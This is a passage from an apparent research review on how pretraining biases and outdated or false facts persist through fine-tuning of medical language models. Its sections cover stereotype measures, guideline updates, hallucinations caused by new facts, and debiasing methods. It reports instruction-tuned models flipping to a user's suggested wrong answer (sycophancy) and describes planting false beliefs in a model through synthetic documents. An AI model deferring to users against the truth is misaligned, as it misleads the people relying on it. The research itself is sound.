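This is positive when $u$ and $v$ occur near each other more often than expected by chance. From step 2,000 on, the models preferred the stereotyped sentence more often where the text linked the group more strongly to the stereotype. The relationship held after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length, and it fits the timing, though it is only a correlation.

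It is much less clear which pretraining data a developer should change. The researchers compared 25 models trained on different mixtures of data. Leaving out Reddit moved the gender score closer to 50% on both of their benchmarks, but it moved the race score in opposite directions on the two. Scores also vary by chance. Across ten runs of a small model that differed only in random seed, the overall CrowS-Pairs score varied by 4 percentage points and the physical appearance score by 19. The physical appearance category has only 72 pairs, so a 19-point difference amounts to about 14 pairs.

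### Activation patching

A model's bias score could stay stable through post-training even if a different mechanism now produces the bias. Yahia and colleagues investigated this possibility with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another.

They ran each sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded the activations, the vectors that the network computes for every token at every layer.
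2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embedding of the word that names the group, such as "Italy". This removes much of the information about which group the sentence describes.
3. In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored the clean activation at one token and one layer.

If restoring that one activation brings the preference for the stereotype back, the activation carries information that causes the bias. The researchers measured the preference as the average difference in log-probability between the stereotyped sentence and its counterpart, again adjusted for length:

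$$\text{LPD} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log P_\theta(x_i^{\text{stereo}}) - \log P_\theta(x_i^{\text{anti}})\right].$$

The normalized indirect effect (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that the patch recovers:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{LPD}_{\text{restored}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LPD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LPD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

Suppose the preference is 0.10 in the clean run and 0.02 in the corrupted run. A patch that raises it to 0.06 has an NIE of 0.5. An NIE of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean-run preference, and an NIE of 0 means it had no effect.

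The researchers then patched between models, copying clean activations from a base model into the corrupted run of its instruction-tuned version, and the other way round. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 (1 to 1.5 billion parameters each), this recovered about as much of the preference as patching a model with its own activations. The two versions evidently still represent these stereotypes in much the same way. The most influential tokens and layers also stayed largely the same.

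The strength of the preference did change. For stereotypes about professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The NIE can't show such changes because it is divided by each model's own effect.

All of these measurements use the probabilities a model assigns to given sentences. A model's own writing can change more than these probabilities do, as it did in Gadhia and colleagues' story experiment. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but the smaller OLMo 2 models favoured particular answer letters so strongly that the test's bias scores were unreliable.

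*Aligning to What?* (2025) reports that bias similarly persists under preference tuning. It measured covert bias, which appears when a model responds differently to African American English and standard American English. Llama 3 and Mistral started with very different patterns of this bias, and DPO with several preference datasets did little to change them.

### A bias that comes mostly from instruction tuning

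Some biases do come from later training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how easily a misleading cue can change a model's answer. The cues included irrelevant facts, worked examples with wrong answers, and a user's remark that they believe the answer is C. The researchers counted a flip when the model answered correctly without the cue but chose the suggested wrong answer with it.

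They ran the same prompts on the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models:

| Model | Flips, base | Flips, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

A model can flip only on questions it answers correctly without the cue, so the base models may have had fewer chances to flip. That could hardly explain a 500-fold difference in Llama. The researchers also looked for traces of the bias in the base models' activations and found only a weak signal, except in Qwen2.5. They note that Qwen2.5's pretraining data included text written by instruction-tuned models, which may explain the exception, but they could not test this.

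These results are compatible with the findings on stereotypes. Web text is full of associations between groups and traits, but most base models have had little training in assistant behavior, which includes deferring to a user. The distinction matters less to the hospital, because if it starts from an instruction-tuned model, its adapted model can inherit biases from either stage.

### Medical models and their general counterparts

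None of the experiments so far used domain data. A hospital's notes cover fewer subjects than general instruction data and may repeat the same biased descriptions thousands of times, so domain training could affect particular biases more strongly.

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *CLIMB*, compared medical models with general ones. They gave each model the name of a diagnosis followed by "is related to the name:" and recorded the probability of first names typical of eight groups (women and men who are White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). If $s(d, g)$ is the average probability of group $g$'s names for diagnosis $d$, and $\mu_d$ is the mean over all groups $G$, the disparity is

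$$\text{AssocMAD}_d = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \left| \frac{s(d, g) - \mu_d}{\mu_d} \right|.$$

A value of 0.3 means that a group's association with the diagnosis typically differs from the mean by 30%. The table gives averages for diagnoses that are not specific to one sex.

| Medical model | Disparity | General model in the comparison | Disparity | What the medical model started from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
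| BioMistral 7B | 0.32 | Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 0.29 | The same Mistral model |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 0.55 | Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0.36 | Llama 3 8B, version unclear |
| Asclepius 7B | 0.67 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.77 | Llama 2 7B, not the Chat version |
| Meditron 7B | 0.20 | Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0.77 | Llama 2 7B, not the Chat version |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical training may add bias, citing BioMistral and OpenBioLLM. But only BioMistral is clearly compared with the model it was trained from, and the difference there is small. BioMistral's developers also merged it with the original Mistral model after training, which probably reduced any change caused by the medical training. Meditron looks far less biased than Llama 2 Chat, but Llama 2 Chat's instruction tuning could have produced much of that gap.

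The BioMistral comparison does contain a good example of an inherited bias. A model should favour women's names for diagnoses that only women can have, and men's names for those that only men can have. Mistral did so for 13% of the female-only diagnoses and 81% of the male-only ones, and BioMistral's figures were identical. Either continued pretraining on medical papers had not corrected this basic error, or the merge had restored it.

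CLIMB also tests diagnosis directly, using 199 hospital records of White men in which the stated sex, ethnicity or insurance was changed. Almost every model found a smaller share of the correct diagnoses when the stated sex was changed to female. The drop was 4.3 percentage points for BioMistral and 3.5 for Mistral, but none of the differences in this test were statistically significant.

The large relative changes in the other medical models' scores provide little evidence about bias, because these models can barely do the task. OpenBioLLM's score fell by 95% in relative terms, but it was only about 5% to begin with. Asclepius and Meditron found even fewer of the correct diagnoses, while the general models in the same comparisons found between 26% and 34%.

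### Are ClinicalBERT's biases its own?

In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) claims to identify where a medical model's biases come from. The model, ClinicalBERT, is a version of BERT whose developers continued its pretraining on notes from one American hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted a description such as "Black female" before "patient", and masked a word such as "agitated" or "refused". Soetan then compared the probabilities the model gave for the missing word for each group with those for White men.

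In 21 of 32 statistically significant results (66%), the model's difference between groups ran in the opposite direction from the difference in the notes. For Black patients, this was true of 12 of 15 results. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, but the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for White men. Soetan concludes that the model amplifies bias instead of inheriting it from its training data.

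The evidence doesn't support that conclusion well. Amplification normally means exaggerating an existing difference, but these results show the difference reversed. More importantly, Soetan did not run the test on BERT. If the hospital notes do not explain a bias, BERT's earlier training on general text is an obvious possible source, which would mean ClinicalBERT inherited the bias after all.

The count of 21 out of 32 is also weak evidence, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if both directions were equally likely. The audit's full tables list only 17 significant results. The word frequencies also seem to come from very little text. Every rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 words. In a sample that small, one more occurrence of a word could reverse the direction of a difference.

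### Domain training that reduced a bias

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) compare an adapted model with its starting model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with a form of LoRA to assign one of five urgency levels to children in an emergency department. The training data included over 117,000 case descriptions with the levels that nurses had assigned. They then added one detail at a time, such as the family's language or insurance, to 352 cases and counted how often the predicted level changed.

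The added details changed 16.0% of the starting model's predictions and 5.3% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model had still not learned to ignore all additions, since it raised the urgency in every case when the researchers added that the child was having a seizure. The starting model did so in 86% of cases.

Part of this improvement is greater stability rather than less bias, since even stating that a family spoke English changed 19% of the starting model's predictions. The differences between groups are more informative. The starting model raised the urgency in 17.1% of cases when the family needed an interpreter and in 4.8% when it spoke English. After fine-tuning, both figures were 1.7%. The starting model also lowered the urgency more often for children from well-off neighbourhoods than for those from deprived ones, but fine-tuning only narrowed this gap, from 6.2 percentage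 points to 4.0.

This fits the argument that training corrects a flaw when the data contradicts it. The labels presumably depended mostly on symptoms, so reacting to irrelevant details would have raised the loss. Training on notes that describe some groups of patients more harshly would not correct bias in this way. *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health* (2026) likewise reports that different medical datasets led to different levels of gender stereotyping.

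### Topic and style

Training on domain text also gives a model preferences unrelated to social groups. Gururangan and colleagues found that training on biomedical papers raised RoBERTa's loss on general text. Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, worked out what such a change consists of. They trained GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million biomedical abstracts and measured how each model changed from its own starting point.

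Their method relies on pairs of texts that differ in one respect. They had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts in a casual style with the same content, for example, or on a non-medical topic with the same structure. Another set kept the topic and style but made the facts false. If $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ are the academic and casual versions of abstract $i$, the model's preference for academic style is approximately

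$$\log \frac{P_\theta(\text{academic})}{P_\theta(\text{casual})} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[\log P_\theta(x_i^A) - \log P_\theta(x_i^B)\right].$$

Fine-tuning strongly increased the preference for biomedical topics and academic style. These two shifts accounted for most of both the improvement on biomedical text and the deterioration on general web text. Learning facts accounted for only a small part of either.

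The shifts in topic and style were also easy to learn. They were strongest in about the first ten tokens of a text, where they appeared after training on only 1,000 to 10,000 abstracts. With LoRA, the shifts were almost as strong as with full fine-tuning, while training as little as 0.02% of the parameters. A higher learning rate made them stronger, and mixing in some Wikipedia text reduced them only slightly.

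A hospital should therefore expect its adapted model to drift towards the subject matter and style of its notes, even after light training. That may be welcome in a discharge summary, but less so in a letter to a patient. Medical knowledge, usually the reason for using domain text, came more slowly. It grew steadily with the amount of text, did not improve with a higher learning rate, and was lower when LoRA limited the number of trainable parameters.

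## Wrong and outdated facts: what survives fine-tuning and what fine-tuning adds

Zhang and Wu found that a model learns the style of medical text much faster than its facts. A fact is probably even harder to teach when the pretrained model already has a different answer. Suppose the hospital's model learned an old dose limit from the web, and the hospital's documents give a lower one. After training on those documents, the model may give the new limit when a doctor asks for it directly, but go back to the old one when the doctor describes a patient.

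### Why the old answer survives

Next-token training reaches its lowest loss when the probability of each answer matches how often that answer occurs in the same context. If the old limit follows a phrase $n_{\text{old}}$ times in the training text and the new one follows it $n_{\text{new}}$ times, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{new}) = \frac{n_{\text{new}}}{n_{\text{old}} + n_{\text{new}}}.$$

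If 900 training pages give the old limit and 100 give the new one, a well-trained model still assigns 90% probability to the old limit. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) describes the same pattern. The more often a fact appears in training, the more strongly the model associates it with the question, and a fact that has changed over time tends to leave the model with several competing answers.

Fine-tuning makes the new limit more likely, because the model now trains only on the hospital's text. With enough training, it will give the new limit in sentences that read like that text. In other sentences, the change depends on the dot product of gradients described earlier, which may be small for a patient's question in everyday language. The model can then still give the answer it learned from the web.

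The hospital's own archive may also contain both answers, if it covers the years before and after the guideline changed. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) fine-tuned four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on conflicting facts. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability (0.43 and 0.41 in GPT-2 XL), while facts without a conflict got 0.60 to 0.66. With reworded prompts, GPT-2 XL produced both answers in 48% of cases, and the other models in over 65%.

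Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how much text it takes to override a fact. They taught Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, by training it with LoRA on invented articles, textbooks and news stories. The model typically began to favor the false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, about that one fact. The lower the probability the original model gave the false answer, the harder that answer was to teach.

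Attributing the documents to well-known people and institutions made no difference, so a hospital cannot assume that a national guideline will influence the model more than a blog just because it is more authoritative. With the number of documents held at 40,000, making them more varied hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but made it much more likely to apply the fact in related tasks. Even then, the effect could depend on the task. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used it in physics problems but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

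In these experiments, Slocum and colleagues replaced facts with false claims. Correcting a false belief may take less text, since the truth should agree better with the rest of what the model has learned, but they did not test this.

### A direct test with changed guidelines

In *FineTuneBench*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether fine-tuning could teach commercial models updated medical guidelines. They collected 125 real guideline changes and wrote a question about each. For each of five models, they kept only the questions that the model did not yet answer according to the new guideline, and drew 50 of them at random. They fine-tuned each model on its 50 questions and the updated answers for up to 20 passes. They then asked the same questions again, along with a short patient case about each guideline.

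| Model | Correct on the trained questions | Correct on the patient cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 36% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16% | 16% |

In one example, an outdated fact survived fine-tuning. GPT-4o originally gave 60 as the age from which healthy adults should routinely get the vaccine against RSV, a respiratory virus. After fine-tuning, it gave the updated age, 75. But when the question described a healthy 72-year-old woman, the fine-tuned model recommended the vaccine and cited the old threshold of 60.

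Some of the patient cases need only a yes or no, so lucky guesses probably account for part of the scores in the last column. The Gemini models barely learned the training questions, which may be due more to the fine-tuning service than to the models. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4o mini answered the questions it had trained on almost perfectly, so a hospital that tested it only on those would have overestimated how well the update worked.

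Other research supports this. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models can recite facts from training but fail to combine them with other facts, and adds that varied examples make new facts easier to use. *MedGUIDE* (2025) trained several models on 55 decision trees from cancer guidelines. Most improved only marginally at applying the guidelines to patients. Meditron 7B nearly doubled its score, but from a low starting point.

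### Disputed medical claims

Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, looked for medical errors in the pretraining data itself. They chose 12 disputed or debunked claims, such as that vaccines cause autism. For each claim they took up to 100 documents in which the two keywords appeared within 200 characters of each other, and had GPT-4o judge whether the document supported the claim, opposed it or did neither. The support ratio is

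$$R_{\text{support}} = \frac{n_{\text{support}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{against}}}.$$

In Dolma, the public corpus used to train earlier OLMo models, the ratio was 66% for magnet therapy as an arthritis treatment, 61% for fluoride as a cause of cancer, 31% for vaccines as a cause of autism, and 4% for microchips in vaccines. But because vaccines come up so often, an estimated 46,000 documents supported the autism claim, compared with about 330 for magnet therapy.

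In OLMo and Alpaca, a model's tendency to support a claim correlated better with the share of documents supporting it than with their number. Alpaca, Flan T5 and OLMo Instruct all failed to deny the claims about fluoride and magnet therapy, for which this share was highest. The formula for $P(\text{new})$ would predict this, since pages that repeat a claim raise its probability and pages that debunk it lower it.

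Jia and colleagues then asked the models about each claim in two ways. They asked directly whether there is any evidence for the claim, and they asked a question that took the claim for granted ("How does chelation therapy treat cancer?"). Four general instruction-tuned models supported the disputed claims in 10% of their answers to direct questions and 31% of their answers to questions that presupposed the claim. When asked directly, all four correctly answered that no reliable evidence supports treating cancer with chelation, which removes metals from the blood. But when the question presupposed that chelation worked, Flan T5 stated that doctors use it for cancer, and two others hinted that it might help.

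Medical training did not remove the problem. A group of medically adapted models, which included Meditron and OpenBioLLM, supported the claims in 17% of answers to direct questions and 27% of answers to questions that presupposed the claims. The figures are pooled, so they don't show how Meditron or OpenBioLLM did individually. They also don't show that medical training made direct answers worse, because the general models' 10% figure comes from only about five answers, with four models and 12 claims.

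Most of the general models in the comparison were also not the ones the medical models started from, so the results show that medical models make these errors but not that they inherited them. They probably did inherit them, because the claims are common on the web and a medical corpus would rarely mention microchips in vaccines.

On a different task, interpreting abbreviations from hospital notes, Jia and colleagues did compare adapted models with their starting models. Me-LLaMA 13B, whose training data included real hospital notes, scored 84%, while the Llama 2 model it came from scored 61%. OpenBioLLM 70B scored 80%, slightly below the 83% of Llama 3 70B. Hospital notes repeat the same abbreviations often, so training on them offers many chances to correct a model that misreads them. "AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in one collection of discharge notes, while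 an estimated 12 documents in all of Dolma use it in that sense. Hospital notes are unlikely to mention magnet therapy that often, so training on them probably offers fewer chances to correct a model's errors about it.

### Superseded medical guidance

Some wrong answers were once correct. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) presents two sets of questions built from the reviews of Cochrane, an organisation that summarises the evidence on medical treatments and updates its summaries. MedRevQA has 16,501 questions, and MedChangeQA has 512 questions on which the conclusion changed. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little.

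Eight models labeled each statement as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. On questions where the correct label had changed, they gave the outdated one in 32% to 41% of cases. The two medical models, PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, both did so in 37% of cases.

These percentages are weak evidence that the models had memorised old conclusions. Random guessing among three labels would produce the outdated one a third of the time, and always answering "not enough information", the most common outdated label, would produce it in 46% of cases. The pattern over time is more convincing, because on the full set, five models' average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, and older reviews appear more often in Dolma.

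Vladika and colleagues did not test the models from which PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral had started, so their study can show that medical models give outdated answers but not that they inherited them. The outdated answers could have come from domain training, because both models trained on research papers, and old papers stay in the literature after newer ones overturn them. A hospital's archive has the same problem, since notes from ten years ago record the practice of that time.

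Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) classified such failures in more detail in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They extracted 1,709 changed recommendations from successive versions of clinical guidelines and, for each one, gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. A judging model then checked whether each answer reflected the change, was clinically correct, and included every relevant part of the new guidance.

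| Model | Reflected the change | Clinically correct | Fully updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Many of the incomplete answers left out a condition, overstated or understated how strongly the guideline recommends something, or got the group of eligible patients wrong. In Qwen3 4B, 5.9% of answers kept outdated content and 4.5% mixed old and new guidance. A mixed answer might name the new drug but keep the old age limit. Outdated content was more common when a guideline had changed the strength or certainty of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced mixed answers to 2.7% but hardly changed the share of fully updated answers.

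Two clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers and judged 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those 144 were also clinically incorrect.

This study also shows an error without showing that the model inherited it from pretraining. MedGemma is a medical version of Google's Gemma, but Zeng and colleagues tested it at 4 and 27 billion parameters and the general Gemma only at 12 billion, so the two were never compared at the same size. The old recommendation was also in the prompt, so a model that repeated it may have copied it from there instead of recalling it from pretraining. The results do show that a model can mishandle a change in guidance even when the new text is in the prompt.

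### Errors that fine-tuning adds

Chen, Raj and colleagues (2024), in *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models*, use "catastrophic inheritance" for the harm that flaws in a model's pretraining data cause in tasks the model is later adapted for. The flaws include duplicated and corrupted text, leaked test questions, thin coverage of rare subjects, and biased or toxic content. Adapted models can also inherit security weaknesses from their starting models. The paper argues for a research programme and reports no new experiments. One of its examples, fine-tuning that weakens a model's safety training, does not fit the name because the fine-tuning itself causes the damage.

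Fine-tuning can damage factual knowledge in this way too. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a common suspicion that training a model on facts it does not know teaches it to hallucinate, or give fluent but false answers. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions about people, places and works, such as where a town is.

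They first had to find out what the model knew. They asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, which sometimes include less likely answers. They then sorted the questions into four categories:

| Category | Most likely answer correct | Sampled answers correct | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
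| Highly known | Always | Any result | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes | Any result | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never | Sometimes | 17% |
| Unknown | Never | Never | 36% |

One study fine-tuned a model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of facts the model did not already know, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point, removing the unknown examples hardly changed the accuracy.

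The harm came as the model went on to learn them. Across all the datasets and stages of training, a linear equation fitted the test accuracy well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}.$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count the training examples of each kind that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If the model learns unknown facts that make up 10% of the dataset, its accuracy falls by about 0.8 percentage points. The effect also appeared on kinds of questions that were not in the training data, but was weaker, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3.

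The results were much worse when the dataset contained only unknown facts. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at its best point to 25.8% after 50 passes. On questions that the original model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on questions it had to answer from memory. A discharge summary mostly restates facts from the notes in the prompt, so fine-tuning on summaries probably carries less of this risk. Training on question-and-answer pairs about new drugs or local procedures is closer to their experiment. The hospital could stop training when accuracy on held-out questions peaks, but the model would then have learned few of the new facts.

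### Why learning new facts damages old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They trained the models on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had reliably known before fine-tuning. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on those other facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained no unknown facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

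The usual explanation, which Gekhman and colleagues favoured in 2024, is that a model learns to guess when it is rewarded for giving answers it had no basis for. Another possibility is that the new facts use up limited storage. To distinguish between these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model which countries invented places are in. Some places had names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. With a million facts to learn, the realistic names reduced the model's accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while the codes reduced it by at most 4.

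Neither explanation predicts this difference, since both versions train the model to give answers it could not have known, and both add the same number of facts. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the new facts interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. In their simplified model of memory, learning that place $j$ is in country $a$ changes the score of country $y$ for another place $h$ by

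$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $k_j$ and $k_h$ are the vectors for the two places, $u_y$ and $u_a$ are the vectors for the two countries, and $\bar{u}$ is the average country vector, weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how similar the places are to the network. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore makes the model likelier to put Milan in Greece, but the same fact about a random code has little effect on Milan. The account predicts which facts will suffer most, but not by how much.

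This result is worrying for medicine, where new drugs often have names similar to those of older drugs, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test drug names. The damage was smaller with ordinary training data. After the small Qwen model trained on 15,000 general instructions, its accuracy on held-out facts fell from 82.0% to 79.5%.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) traced the errors to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. They invented 3,000 people with birth and death years, degrees and universities, and taught a small Qwen model about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about these facts. For one kind of fact, such as the degree, every question was about a person the model had never seen. Its accuracy on that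 kind of fact fell by more than half, even for people it had learned about earlier.

A small number of unknown facts did far more harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. As the errors increased, the model gave less attention to the person's name in the question and relied more on the surrounding words. The errors spread mainly through shared wording. After the model trained on a reasoning task with unknown facts, accuracy fell by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning but different wording.

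Dang and colleagues tested whether attention was a cause by penalizing changes in the outputs of the attention layers. The model made fewer errors, which supports their explanation. But on questions about real people and places, errors fell even though the model's attention to the names dropped further than without the penalty, so attention to names cannot be the whole cause.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found no such shift. In its experiments, fine-tuning on new individuals destroyed much of the model's recall of earlier ones, but the attention patterns stayed "remarkably stable". Recall collapsed within the first few hundred training steps, before the model had learned much about the new individuals, whereas in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments the harm came late. If a hospital's model behaved like this, stopping training early would not protect its recall of earlier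 facts.

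## Reducing inherited biases and errors

Training a model on new facts can damage its knowledge of old ones, so more fine-tuning isn't always the best way to fix a wrong answer. A hospital could instead start from a debiased model, change the training data or loss function, or leave the weights unchanged and put the right document in the prompt.

### Debiasing before domain training

Steed and colleagues found that debiasing RoBERTa's word embeddings made almost no difference to the classifiers they trained from it. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues had more success in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), where they reduced bias while RoBERTa learned a task.

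Upstream bias mitigation has two stages. In the upstream stage, researchers fine-tune the model on a labelled dataset while penalizing bias. They then replace the final classification layer with a new one and fine-tune the model on a second dataset without the penalty. If the method works, one team can debias the model for everyone who adapts it later.

For hate speech, the penalty targets words that name a group, such as "Muslim". If $\phi(w, x)$ is how much the prediction for text $x$ changes when the word $w$ is missing, the upstream loss is

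$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap \mathcal{W}} \phi(w, x)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{W}$ is the list of such words and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This did not work for gender bias, so there they trained the model to hide a person's gender from a second classifier that tried to read it from the model's internal representations.

The experiments covered four tasks: detecting hate speech, detecting toxic posts, predicting occupations from biographies, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The table shows the hate speech results on posts from the social network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. The score is the sum of the gaps between each group's false alarm rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

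| Upstream data, then downstream data | No upstream stage | Upstream stage, no penalty | Upstream stage with penalty | Penalty in downstream training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of Gab, then the other half | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Upstream mitigation achieved 69%, 49% and 60% of the reduction from applying the penalty downstream. But much of this came from training on an extra hate speech dataset, which lowered the score even without a penalty. When the two datasets came from different sites, the upstream penalty itself produced reductions only 11% and 18% as large as the downstream one. These differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they could be due to chance.

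The results for the other tasks were mixed. The toxicity classifier correctly left 78.8% of tweets in African American English unflagged. Upstream mitigation raised this share to 81.2%, whereas debiasing during downstream training lowered it to about 77%. On the pronoun task, the gap in score between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences was 8.0 without an upstream stage. Training on occupations first widened the gap to 10.5, or to 9.3 with debiasing.

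### Rebalancing the training data

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each training example in which only the person's group is different. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On Fairness of Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Models*, tested a closely related idea with translation from Turkish, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she". A model that translates into English therefore has to choose between sentences such as these:

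- The developer argued with the designer because *he* did not like the design.
- The developer argued with the designer because *she* did not like the design.

As with the old and new dose limits, training should bring the probabilities of "he" and "she" close to their shares in the data. Consistent with this, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B produced stereotypical and counter-stereotypical sentences about equally often after fine-tuning on a balanced set of translations, but strongly favoured the stereotypes after fine-tuning on a stereotypical set.

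Balancing pronouns barely helped Steed and colleagues' occupation classifier, probably because that classifier never outputs a pronoun. In translation, the biased choice is part of the output, so the loss acts on it directly. A hospital training a triage model could get a similar effect by changing the patient's sex in the notes but not the urgency label. It would have to exclude cases where sex matters medically, such as possible pregnancy, and other details in the notes might still reveal the original sex.

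### Whether LoRA is less fair than full fine-tuning

Ding and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether LoRA harms some groups more than full fine-tuning does. They had reason to suspect it because earlier research had found that removing weights from a network can reduce accuracy most for minority groups, and LoRA also limits what a model can fit.

They found no consistent pattern of this kind. LoRA was about as accurate as full fine-tuning for the group with the lowest accuracy, both in detecting hate speech and in classifying photographs of faces. With one small image model, error rates differed more between groups under LoRA than under full fine-tuning, but this gap disappeared with a stronger model. After training on the stereotypical translations, Llama 2 was less biased with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The rank of the LoRA matrices made little difference to fairness, as long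 as it was high enough for good translations.

The study compared groups defined by one characteristic at a time, so it could have missed harm to people who belong to two minority groups. Its tests of generated text could also mislead a hospital, because each model gave mostly one answer regardless of the question. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about the gender of people who had written online reviews, the fully fine-tuned Llama 2 answered "yes" for over 99% of reviews and the LoRA version answered "no" for 99%. Rewording the question to reverse the meaning of "yes" and "no" did not help.

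### Adding terms to the loss

Chang, Chang and Wu (2024), in *BA-LoRA*, start from the opposite premise, that LoRA's small updates may be unable to correct inherited flaws and may amplify them. Their method adds three terms to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{diversity}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{SVD}}.$$

The consistency term penalises differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token probabilities and the original model's, to preserve existing knowledge. The diversity term rewards the model for spreading probability more evenly over the most plausible next tokens, so that it doesn't collapse onto a few common answers. The SVD term is meant to stop the model from fitting noise. It takes the matrix $Z$ of output scores for a batch and rewards the model when a few strong patterns account for most of it:

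$$L_{\text{SVD}} = -\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\lVert Z \rVert_F}.$$

Here $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$ are the $k$ largest singular values of $Z$, which measure the strength of its main patterns, and $\lVert Z \rVert_F$ measures its overall size.

On a test of school mathematics, Llama 2 7B scored 42.7% with ordinary LoRA and 51.5% with PiSSA, the LoRA variant on which BA-LoRA builds. Adding BA-LoRA's three terms raised the score to 55.9%. The consistency term helped most on its own, raising the score to 54.3%. BA-LoRA needed 16% more memory and 12% more training time than PiSSA.

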